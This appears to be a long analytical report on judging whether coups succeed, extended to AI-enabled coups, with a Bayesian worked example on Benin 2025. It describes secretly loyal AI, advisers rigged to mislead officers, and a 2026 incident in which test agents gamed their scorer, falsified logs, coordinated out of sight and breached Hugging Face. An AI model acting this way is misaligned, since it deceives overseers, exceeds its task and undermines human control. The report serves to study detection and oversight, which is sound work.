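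This path fits the account of a coup as a battle better than any other. The company would have to defeat or deter a national army that still had human soldiers, but it would not need any garrison to change sides, so the usual question of whether officers are wavering would be irrelevant. An observer could learn from where the army's forces were and whether they could still communicate, as Luttwak would expect.

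### A self-coup with AI help

Most of Forethought's self-coup scenario resembles what has happened in El Salvador. In the scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides through carefully targeted campaigns, and he prosecutes opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and takes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can meaningfully oppose him.

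In El Salvador, a useful test was whether any body could still reverse each step and whether officials obeyed that body. The test still applies, but obedience is harder to observe when AI does the officials' work. Police who kept detaining people after a court ruled against it had made a choice that reporters could ask them about. Forethought worries most about automation in institutions meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. If software loyal to the president replaces an election official, an observer should treat that as the loss of a check, even if no law has changed.

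A less obvious sign is heavier use of existing laws against a leader's opponents. Governments often hold legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them in full. This would not show up in new legislation, but an observer could look for it by comparing how often the authorities investigate government and opposition supporters under the same old laws. Another sign is the source of the state's revenue. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers, and Forethought thinks taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

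### An adviser that declares the winner

In the last scenario, the military is still made up of people, but most of them consult the same AI system for strategic advice because it is better than its competitors. A group of senior officials gains control of the system. At a moment they choose, they have it tell all military personnel that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy key buildings and meet no serious resistance.

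An AI adviser could give plotters a way to do what Singh calls "making a fact" without a broadcast. Davidson mentions a tactic from Singh's book in which plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone present has agreed. Nobody objects, and each officer takes the others' silence as confirmation. An AI adviser could do something similar for a whole army without bringing anyone into the same room. Its messages would be private, but officers who knew that their colleagues used the same system could guess that they had all received the same answer. This comes close to the common knowledge that a broadcast creates.

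An officer who doubted the advice would naturally call a colleague. If the colleague had asked the same system, they would agree without either having independent evidence. An outside observer could then infer less from quiet garrisons about what officers wanted. The observer could still tell that nobody was resisting, and the coup could succeed because of that.

The older indicators work better on this path than on any other, because people still make the decisions. A coup of this kind could also fail quickly. Turkey's special forces commander and navy chief publicly opposed the coup there at two in the morning, and similar statements would show that the adviser was wrong about what officers most needed to know. Observers should look for named commanders speaking in their own voices on a channel that does not run through the adviser. Officers who joined under a false impression might later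 regret it, so the plotters' position could remain weak for some days after they appeared to have won.

### When nobody can refuse

Observers can learn something about who is likely to win from an officer's choice of side, because he could have chosen otherwise. He hears rumours from colleagues and knows his own troops, and he risks prison or death if he guesses wrong. A machine built to obey one person has no stake in ending up on the winning side, so its actions can show observers who controls it but not who anyone expects to win.

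The absence of defections would lose its value as evidence especially fast. Suppose a plot needs ten units that decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of openly refusing if the attempt will succeed and a 20% chance if it will fail. These figures are invented. The chance that none refuses is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, in a successful attempt and 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, in a failing one, so the likelihood ratio of seeing no refusal is about 5.6. If machines that never refuse replace nine of the ten units, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, and an observer could learn almost nothing from the absence of refusals.

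A refusal by the one remaining human unit would probably be only weak evidence that the attempt is failing. The other nine units cannot follow its example, so its refusal would do the plotters little harm, and such refusals would become nearly as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, rather than the 5/20, or 0.25, that these figures give.

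Hesitation would become a less useful sign for the same reason. The soldiers' delay in Seoul was a sign of weakness, but a delay among machines would more likely come from a lost connection or a legal check in their software, and it might end without warning. Strikes work because rulers need what the strikers produce. If AI systems could produce it, a general strike might have no effect even if millions of people joined, so an observer should check both how many workers have stayed at home and whether the power stations are still running.

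Observers would still see bloodshed, but it might no longer suggest that a coup is failing. Singh interprets it as a bad sign for plotters, but that interpretation depends on people's reluctance to kill their compatriots, which might not constrain machines. A successful attempt could then involve heavy casualties, and an absence of casualties might show only that nobody dared to resist.

AI could help plotters even if only part of the army were automated. Davidson argues that it would be enough for a tenth of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A cautious designer might choose that default to keep machines out of politics. Niger's garrisons also helped the plotters in 2023 by staying in barracks, but the soldiers could have decided to intervene. Whoever struck first would know in advance that machines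 required to stay inactive would not.

### What to watch instead

Forethought proposes several safeguards against AI-enabled coups. Most can also serve as indicators, because an observer can check whether they exist and whether they remain in place through the first hours of an attempt.

It recommends, for example, that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each command a small group of machines, or large groups could need several people's approval to act. If a leader abolished one of these approval requirements during a crisis, an observer should take it about as seriously as the sudden replacement of a palace guard's commander.

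Organisation charts will not always show who has this control. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It will build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* adds that it will have "service-like authorities". Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up a component command. Supplying autonomous systems is different from ordering them into action, so the announcement is weak evidence about who could send them into Washington.

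Once an attempt had begun, an observer could learn more from which suppliers' machines joined it. If only one company's machines joined, the likely cause would be a hidden loyalty or a security flaw in that company's products, and the other machines might still resist. If all of them joined, a flawed command structure would be the likelier cause, and less would remain to oppose the plotters. However, machines from every supplier also act alike when they follow lawful orders. Forethought also warns that several manufacturers may rely on the same AI company's systems, so one hidden loyalty could reach all of their products.

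Access to the strongest models and unexplained use of computing power are better signs of danger than of a coup's success. A coup leader should start with lower odds if legislators, auditors and rival companies have AI nearly as good as his. That balance would rarely shift within hours, although a sudden loss of access for auditors or employees would be alarming. Computing use is harder to interpret. Outsiders may be able to estimate how much electricity a data centre draws, but a company has many innocent reasons not to disclose what its computers are doing. This indicator would be useful only if AI companies told outside bodies who was using their systems, for what and with how much computing power, as Forethought recommends.

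In the first hours, the best substitute is probably to check whether lawful overseers can still inspect the machines or shut them down. Forethought suggests human-controlled remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. If the defence ministry used one and the machines stopped, the plotters would have lost that part of their force. If the machines kept moving, which reporters nearby could see, the ministry would have lost control of them. But plotters who captured the switch could disable machines loyal to the government, so an observer has to know who pressed it as well as whether it worked.

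No real attempt has tested any of these substitutes. Researchers have begun similar work on the related danger of people losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) covers indications and warning for such cases.

### Objections to the scenarios

Automated forces would depend on people for some time, because machines need power, spare parts and repairs. They might seize a capital before they needed servicing, but holding it for seven days would be much harder if the mechanics stayed at home. Forethought expects robots to take over physical work too, and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot could eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, compared with $18 in 2025. It accepts that building robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress. Until such robots exist, an observer could check on the second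 and third days whether technicians were turning up for work and whom they were working for.

Rivals might also use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over the country it supplied. He thinks this is partly because the weapons needed soldiers and partly because several manufacturers would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a market with only one to three leading AI companies would weaken the second. Competition protects less against a president's coup than a company's, because even many rival companies could do little about a flawed command structure when they cannot install their software on the government's robots.

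Davidson himself raises a further difficulty for companies. A modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and giving them all the same secret loyalty might prove too hard. Contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and military security services already look for foreign interference. Someone could also discover the loyalty years later with a test that did not exist when the company trained the system. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* likewise argues that a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm only if three separate conditions held at once. A president who openly demands obedient AI systems faces few of these problems. This path is the one observers have the best chance of seeing in advance, and it may well be the most likely.

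*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought explains this well for audits but less well for the final hours of an attempt. In the story of Nathan Reeves, the generals watch helplessly, but the story does not explain why no human unit was within reach of the White House or why nobody had built an off-switch. Since these are illustrations, the gaps do not refute the argument, but they show an observer where a real attempt might fail.

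### How far current systems have come

AI has come closest to the published scenarios in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic developed in 2026, could carry out multi-stage attacks and find and exploit software flaws by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The Next Web (September 2026) reports that the Institute tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. In July 2026, AI agents also broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

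These results make it more plausible that someone could compromise military systems. But a system that attacks targets nobody assigned to it is risky in a plan that depends on secrecy and exact timing, because an unexpected attack might alert the government before the rest of the plan had begun.

A limited form of exclusive access already exists. Anthropic restricted Mythos to its own staff, a small group of customers, and partners who use it to repair important software. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers the full hacking capabilities of Astra. Both arrangements spread access far more widely than Forethought's scenarios, in which one person or a handful of officials controls the best systems. Still, the companies choose who gets access, and an outsider cannot easily tell what their most senior executives can do.

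The evidence for hidden loyalties comes mostly from research. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into models with publicly available weights in ways that tests of the models' outputs miss. The paper also describes a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a deployed system can favour a particular person, which is far less than an army changing sides on command. Skill at political strategy, which the self-coup scenario requires, is harder to assess. Davidson expected in 2025 that AI systems would develop it later than skill at coding or mathematics, because developers cannot automatically score a political plan.

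Military automation is much further behind. Autonomous weapons were not yet widespread in November 2026, according to an AFP report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), though analysts had recorded Russia using them in Ukraine and the United States using them in strikes on Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti* reports that fully autonomous Russian drones have killed people. A drone that can find and strike a target still cannot occupy a ministry or guard a captured president.

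According to the Russian magazine Expert, drone swarms are also limited by overloaded communication channels, the computing power each drone can carry and the shortage of human attention. The more drones one operator supervises, the more often he has to leave a decision to the software. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, warns in the AFP report about operators who merely agree to whatever a system proposes. During a coup, an observer would learn very little from such an operator's approval, but more from a refusal, because he would have had to break a habit to refuse.

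Governments disagree about whether to set binding limits on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly supported negotiating rules for them, while the United States, Russia and three others voted against, tv3.lt reports. Rules that required meaningful human control would give observers a published standard to check a government against. Without such rules, observers have to rely on what each military chooses to disclose about its chain of command.

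The rigged adviser requires the least new hardware of any scenario, because soldiers and their weapons stay as they are. Militaries already use AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, for example, combines satellite images, drone video and other data and marks possible targets on a map. NATO countries adopted it in 2025, according to Expert, and an operator still decides whether to strike. Officers would have to trust such a system far more than they need to for marking targets before it could mislead them about which government to obey in a coup. Observers can already find out how many commanders rely on the same system and whether they have another way to reach one another if it fails.

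## The 2026 AI agent incidents: how soon machine actions are noticed

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In June 2026 AI agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither incident was an attempt to seize power, but both are evidence of how quickly outsiders notice what AI agents are doing and trace it to a source. Hugging Face took about two days to notice the intrusion, and about nine days passed before anyone worked out whose agents they were.

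### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure the hacking skills of two models, OpenAI ran them as agents with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written.

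Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gives times in UTC.

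| Event | Date | Time since the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | |
| Hugging Face cuts off their access | 13 July | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI says so publicly | 21 July | 10 days |
| METR publishes the number of agents | 26 August | 46 days |

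Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last recorded action was on Monday at 14:14, so detection probably came on Monday, between 43 and 58 hours after the first breach. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend made the delay worse.

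The detection lag, which includes the time to trace an action to its source, was about nine days. But Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing whose they were, so the lag that mattered for stopping the attack was about two days.

Either figure is long compared with a coup. In Turkey the detection lag was about 75 minutes, and the plotters had lost by dawn. Martial law in South Korea lasted six hours. The fighting in Niamey in 2026 was over by the same evening. The 2023 coup there was slower, but by the second evening President Bazoum was unlikely to return to power. These are selected cases, not a measured average, but all four were largely settled in less time than Hugging Face took to notice the agents. Nine days is also long enough for a coup to pass the seven-day test.

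The Medicare case took even longer to notice. The agents gained access in June, the access was discovered in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September. Going by the months alone, the access went undetected for one to three months, and the government learned of it two to four months after it began. The dates don't show how many agents took part or what gave them away, so they support only a rough comparison. Even a two-month lag is about 250 times as long as martial law lasted in Seoul.

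### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before 11 July. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to agents in the same kind of test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken control of an internal system. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, those in charge of incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another.

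The staff on call might have been reasonable to ignore any one of these warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that one test in 1,000 leads to an attack on an outside company, and that a warning appears in 90% of those tests and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 18, so a single warning would raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only about 1.8%. Two independent warnings would raise it to 24%, and three to 85%. OpenAI's warnings arose from related activity, so they were not independent and would have raised the probability by less. But someone who had seen all three would still have had much more reason to worry than the people who each dealt with one.

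Hugging Face had a similar problem. Several of its security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, 44% of them on a single Saturday. Hugging Face explained that the thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful path, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Human plotters try to make few mistakes because each one might expose them, but when agents can fail thousands of times with little consequence, the sheer number of failures may make them hard to follow.

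Noticing the agents did not stop them immediately either. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert while the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, but an attacker could have tried. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything running on the research model and related models, but six days later it found one more version still in use.

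One way to judge whether an AI-enabled coup is succeeding is whether lawful overseers can still switch the machines off, but this can take time to establish. OpenAI owned the computers, had the legal right to stop the tests and faced no armed opposition, yet it needed ten days from the alert to find the last version. A defence ministry that failed to stop its machines in the first hour might therefore still regain control of them.

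Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew, and when, comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at a short period in July. METR gives a slightly longer period, starting on 26 June, but says that OpenAI's response was outside its remit and that it did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI's report is more believable because it admits things that embarrass the company, and Hugging Face's account independently supports the main dates of the attack.

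### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available one without restrictions, but neither was right. The public knew no more on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the incident as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

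OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had taken its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its own agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI learned of its role from this exchange, according to the reconstruction in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear when, or whether anyone at Hugging Face had understood what it meant.

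The victim and the owner of the machines were able to trace the attack to its source because both wanted to know the answer and they compared evidence. A plotter who owned the machines would have no reason to compare evidence with the victim. Outsiders would then have to identify him from the victim's evidence alone. Hugging Face made two wrong guesses in July when it relied on that evidence.

The delay could have had political consequences. Security expert Bruce Schneier remarked that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). For five days after the disclosure, nobody outside the two companies could rule out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. That is much longer than a leader would need to use the attack as a pretext for emergency powers.

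Outsiders also found it hard to tell what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face, the victim, had only the actions it recovered, and inferred from them that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR had the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Both could be partly right, since the agents did download a private set of test material.

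### The limits of privileged evidence

METR's access allowed it to learn several things that nobody could have learned from outside, including how many agents took part and how they organised themselves. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. When the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

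By contrast, the officers Singh interviewed were cautious, which gives observers time and information. The agents had little to lose. METR found that many agents that believed they had already spoiled their own chances ran experiments that could ruin their tasks but might help other agents. Observers would probably not see a period of wavering among such agents.

But even privileged records can be wrong. The agents believed the scorer would read their action logs, so they developed ways to falsify those logs. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries. The falsified entries it found were all small, obvious tests, but METR cannot rule out having missed subtler ones.

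The investigators also depended on AI to read the records, many of which ran to millions of words or more. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but these refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open model on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. AI can therefore shorten the detection lag considerably, but defenders need a model that the suspected company cannot withdraw or alter.

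Investigations like METR's take too long to help on the first night of a coup. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, spread over almost three weeks, and examined only part of the incident. A full independent investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Two frameworks for earlier warning

In the months before the attack, two groups published lists of warning signs of loss of control, in which an AI system departs so far from its limits that its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the results. In a coup, by contrast, the AI may obey one person perfectly. The lists are still relevant because either danger could involve machines acting without their lawful owners' permission.

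Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They call a behaviour that might signal loss of control an indicator, and documented evidence that it has occurred an indication. The distinction keeps people from mistaking a plausible worry for an observed event. Unlike the indicators of a coup, which are observed facts, these indicators are categories to watch. The table lists all seven, along with judgments about who could see each one, which are inferences drawn partly from the July attack.

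| Indicator | What outsiders might see | What needs privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | Very little | The model's written reasoning, and tests of it |
| Manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI against human control | Conversations that users publish | Messages between agents |
| Deception | False statements that users can check | Logs that show what the system really did |
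| Self-preservation | Copies on somebody else's servers | Attempts to avoid shutdown or correction |
| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Intrusions, as seen by the victim | Whose system it was |
| Pursuit of a goal its designers did not intend | Odd or harmful results | What the designers did intend |
| Gradual drift in behaviour | Changes that regular users notice | Records of updates and retraining |

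Outsiders can usually see how a system affects them, but the company or ministry that runs it holds most of the information that would explain those effects. Hugging Face was an outsider in this sense, though it had far better evidence than a journalist or a foreign embassy would have.

The institute's paper also sets out warning levels from 0 to 5, and the July attack shows how hard they are to apply. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. The agents were taking such a test, but they damaged a real company. Level 4 includes measurable harm, deliberate concealment and at least three indicators in a single case, and the attack arguably fits all of these. But Level 4 also refers to widespread incidents in real use, and this was one incident. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, which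 strengthens the case for a higher level but does not settle it.

The paper gives examples of all seven behaviours from experiments, research and real use, but these don't show how often the behaviours occur without any loss of control following. Nobody can work out a likelihood ratio without that figure.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied what people without special access could find. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information), and rated 12 observable traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Two traces that score high on both are conversations in which users report worrying behaviour and mismatches between skill and purpose, such as an attack that shows state-level skill but has a trivial aim. Traffic to the few companies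 that run the most advanced models would reveal a lot but is harder to monitor. Unexpected connections to outside systems would also reveal a lot, but outsiders could rarely see them unless regulators had access. Activity at an inhuman pace scores low because it is easy to imitate.

The paper states that nobody had validated its framework on real incidents, because no confirmed case of loss of control was known. The attack on Hugging Face began 18 days after the paper's date, so it offers a rough test in hindsight. The test suggests that outsiders would have struggled to detect the incident. The research model had no public users who could have reported its behaviour, and the models ran inside OpenAI, so there was probably little revealing traffic for outsiders to find. The agents did route some of their communications through public websites, but noze reports that these were encoded, and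 a simple search of Hugging Face's own logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen credentials.

The attack showed a clear mismatch between skill and purpose, since hundreds of agents broke into a major company to pass a test. But Hugging Face did not know the purpose when it disclosed the attack, so it could not have seen the mismatch then.

One case cannot refute the framework, and this one is consistent with two limits that Bollinger and colleagues accept. Open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and the most revealing evidence is often private. They therefore want AI and cloud companies to share data with independent monitors. They also thought an agent exceeding its role inside an institution was a nearer danger than one that escapes and acquires resources. The July attack looked more like an escape, although the models themselves stayed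 on OpenAI's computers.

### What does not carry over to a coup

The agents were trying to get a passing score and had no political aim, so the attack is not evidence that AI agents would try to take power by themselves. In the cases METR saw, they falsified logs to deceive the scorer and left their reasoning in plain text that anyone at OpenAI could read, so they were not mainly hiding from people. A system with a secret loyalty, built by someone who expected investigators, might take much longer to find. The known detection lags also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed, so the average lag for all incidents could be longer than either of these cases suggests.

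Other differences point towards faster detection. OpenAI had switched off protections that it uses in its public products and believes would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Armies should guard their command systems more closely than a company guards a test environment. Armed robots around a parliament would also be easier to see than a break-in at a data centre, and would be on television within minutes. The two days that Hugging Face took are probably irrelevant to that stage of a coup, but they are a better guide to the preparations, when somebody might be gaining control of the robots' software.

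The nine days it took to identify OpenAI may also be a poor guide to an attempt to seize power, because a human organiser might want to be identified. Plotters have traditionally announced themselves early to win over officers. An organiser whose machines made recruits unnecessary could wait, but he would eventually have to give his name if he wanted ministries and foreign governments to deal with him. His announcement could end the detection lag immediately, whatever investigators had found.

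If military drones stopped responding because of a software fault, an ambitious general could claim to have disabled them and might persuade other officers that he was winning. The failure would not prove that he controlled the drones, but investigators could take days to disprove his claim. A quicker check would be to see whether he could make the drones do something he had announced beforehand.

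## Benin 2025: weighing the indicators together

Observers of a real attempt to seize power seldom get one decisive test, so they have to decide how much weight to give each of several partial reports, some of them false. The attempted coup in Benin on 7 December 2025 is a good worked example because the reports came one at a time over a single day, and the officer who defended the president later described what had happened before the first report.

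### The day as observers saw it

Early that Sunday, eight soldiers with assault rifles appeared on state television. They called themselves the Military Committee for Refoundation, said President Patrice Talon was "removed from office" and proclaimed Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri their leader. AFP's first report, carried in EWN's *Benin military group announces 'removing President Talon from office'* (2025), said nobody knew where Talon was and relayed the French embassy's warning of gunfire at a camp near his residence in Cotonou, the largest city.

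Soon afterwards someone close to Talon told AFP that he was safe and that the plotters were "a small group of people who only control the television". The television signal went off later in the morning. Citizen Digital's *Benin presidency says still in control despite coup attempt* (2025) reports that AFP's journalist saw soldiers blocking the way to the presidency and the television station while residents elsewhere went about their business. Shortly after eleven the interior minister, Alassane Seidou, announced that the armed forces had foiled the attempt. Citizen Digital's *Benin govt says 'foiled' coup attempt* (2025) reports that the situation was still unclear at midday and that AFP's correspondents heard gunfire.

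Nigerian aircraft later bombed the camp the plotters had withdrawn to. That evening Talon appeared on state television and said the situation was "completely under control", according to DW's *Benin* (2025).

The coup attempt began hours before the broadcast. Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tévoédjrè, who commands the Republican Guard, gave a timeline in an interview that Benin Web TV summarises. At 2:10 two generals reported armed, masked men at their homes. At about five, Tigri's special forces attacked the residence while Talon was inside, and the guard drove them off after 45 minutes of fighting, with armoured vehicles on both sides. (Another account puts the assault after seven.) The plotters went to the television station only after that. If Tévoédjrè is right, their main attack had already failed when they made the broadcast, which looked to the world like the start of a coup.

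### The calculation

The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The starting odds are 1 to 1, based on the long-run success rate. Success again means holding power for seven days. Tigri counts as a combat officer because he led a special forces unit but did not head a service. The ratio for combat officers, 0.44, comes from the counts of past attempts. The other ratios in the table are invented to show the method.

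| Report | Ratio if it were the only report | Ratio given the earlier reports | Chance of success after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | | | 50% |
| A lieutenant colonel leads | 0.44 | 0.44 | 31% |
| His men speak on state television | 1.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Gunfire near the residence | 0.8 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Aides say the president is safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 37% |
| The television signal goes off | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15% |
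| A minister says the attempt has failed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Nigerian aircraft bomb the plotters' camp | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Talon speaks on television | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1% |

The last column uses ratios adjusted for earlier reports. Gunfire has a ratio of 1.0 there because Tigri's rank already made violence likely. The table omits the soldiers around the presidency because nobody outside could tell which side they were on.

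The midday figure of 12% is much less exact than it looks. Halving the strength of every invented ratio, so that two such reports count as much as one did before, raises the chance at midday to 20% (mathematically, this means taking the square root of each ratio). Doubling their strength lowers it to about 4%. An observer who started from the success rate of 2003 to 2010, when two in three attempts succeeded, would reach 22%.

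The estimate depends most on the ratio of 0.3 for the lost signal, which was assigned on the assumption that a signal usually goes off because the government has regained the station or the transmitter. If plotters in successful coups lose their signal as often as those in failed coups, perhaps through clumsiness, the ratio is 1 and the chance of success at midday is 32%. So finding out who had switched off the signal would have been more useful that morning than collecting more official statements. The attempt is more likely to fail than to succeed under all these variations, and outside observers could not have claimed much more than that at midday.

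Tévoédjrè could have made a stronger claim. For an outsider, seeing the plotters on air raises the odds that the coup will succeed, because it shows that they can take and hold something. But for someone who had just watched them retreat from the residence, the same broadcast probably lowered those odds, because it showed that they had no better target left to attack. A likelihood ratio depends on what the observer already knows, so two people can be right to revise their odds in opposite directions after the same report.

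### One source counted five times

Several outlets reported that day that the plotters "only control the television", but they attributed the remark differently. Citizen Digital attributes it to a source close to Talon, and DW to "another source". The Star's *Solders oust Benin President Talon from power* (2025) attributes it to an unnamed person in the presidency. Vanguard (2025) attributes it to "the presidency", and credits the foreign minister, Olushegun Adjadi Bakari, with the sentences that followed it in AFP's version, about the army regaining control and the city being secure. Radio France Internationale's early report, in allAfrica's *Benin* (2025), also cites Talon's entourage for the claim that the country was "completely secure".

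The five reports probably came from one person, or from a few people who had agreed on what to say, but a reader who saw them all might have thought that several officials had confirmed the story. If the reader found the claim fairly convincing and gave it a likelihood ratio of 0.5, counting it once would lower their estimate of the chance of success from 40% to 25%, while counting it five times would lower it to 2%.

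Even a ratio of 0.5 overstates the strength of this claim, which matters as evidence of whether Talon was free. In the earlier illustrative figures, plotters capture the leader early in 35% of successful attempts and 13% of failed ones. If aides say the president is safe in 95% of cases when he is free and 60% when he isn't, they will say it in 83% of successful attempts and 90% of failed ones, a ratio of about 0.9. Knowing for certain that Talon was free would give a ratio of 0.75, and the claim can't be stronger evidence than that unless the way it was made reveals something else.

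Bakari's interview with Reuters was slightly better evidence, because he gave his name and would have had to answer for what he said if the plotters had won. But he and the source close to Talon worked for the same government and may have had the same information.

### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios in the first column of numbers gives the coup about a one in 1,400 chance of success by the evening. Using the adjusted ratios gives about one in 90. Either figure is low enough to say that the coup had failed, but an observer who believed the first would ignore almost any later news, such as a second garrison rebelling overnight.

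The difference comes from reports that share a cause. Nigeria acted because Benin's government asked it to, and State House's *President Tinubu Commends Nigeria's Armed Forces for Protecting Democracy in Benin Republic* (2025) describes two requests. A government whose ministers are prisoners cannot easily make such requests. Suppose that ministers are still free to speak at midday in 40% of successful coups and 80% of failed ones, a ratio of 0.5. Suppose also that a neighbour sends aircraft only when ministers are free, and that it does so in 10% of those successful coups and 25% of those failed ones. Air strikes then occur in 4% of successful coups and 20% of failed ones, a ratio of 0.2.

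An observer who multiplied 0.5 by 0.2 would count the ministers' freedom twice. Once the observer knows that they are free, the right ratio for the strikes is 10/25, or 0.4. In general, the ratio for a second report *B* after a first report *A* is

P(*B* | success and *A*) / P(*B* | failure and *A*),

where P means probability and the bar means "given". Few people can estimate this directly during a crisis. A rough substitute is to sort the reports by what caused them and take only the strongest from each group. In Benin most of the government's good news had one cause, which was that the guard had held the residence.

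The strikes' contribution is also unclear. Nigeria said in its statement that its jets helped drive the plotters out of both the television station and the camp. Tévoédjrè mentions strikes only on the camp, at the end of the day, and told AFP that about 100 mutineers had failed to win wider support in the army, according to Ahram Online's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup* (2025). By his account, the aircraft ended an attempt that was already failing, much as the Russians may have done in Niger.

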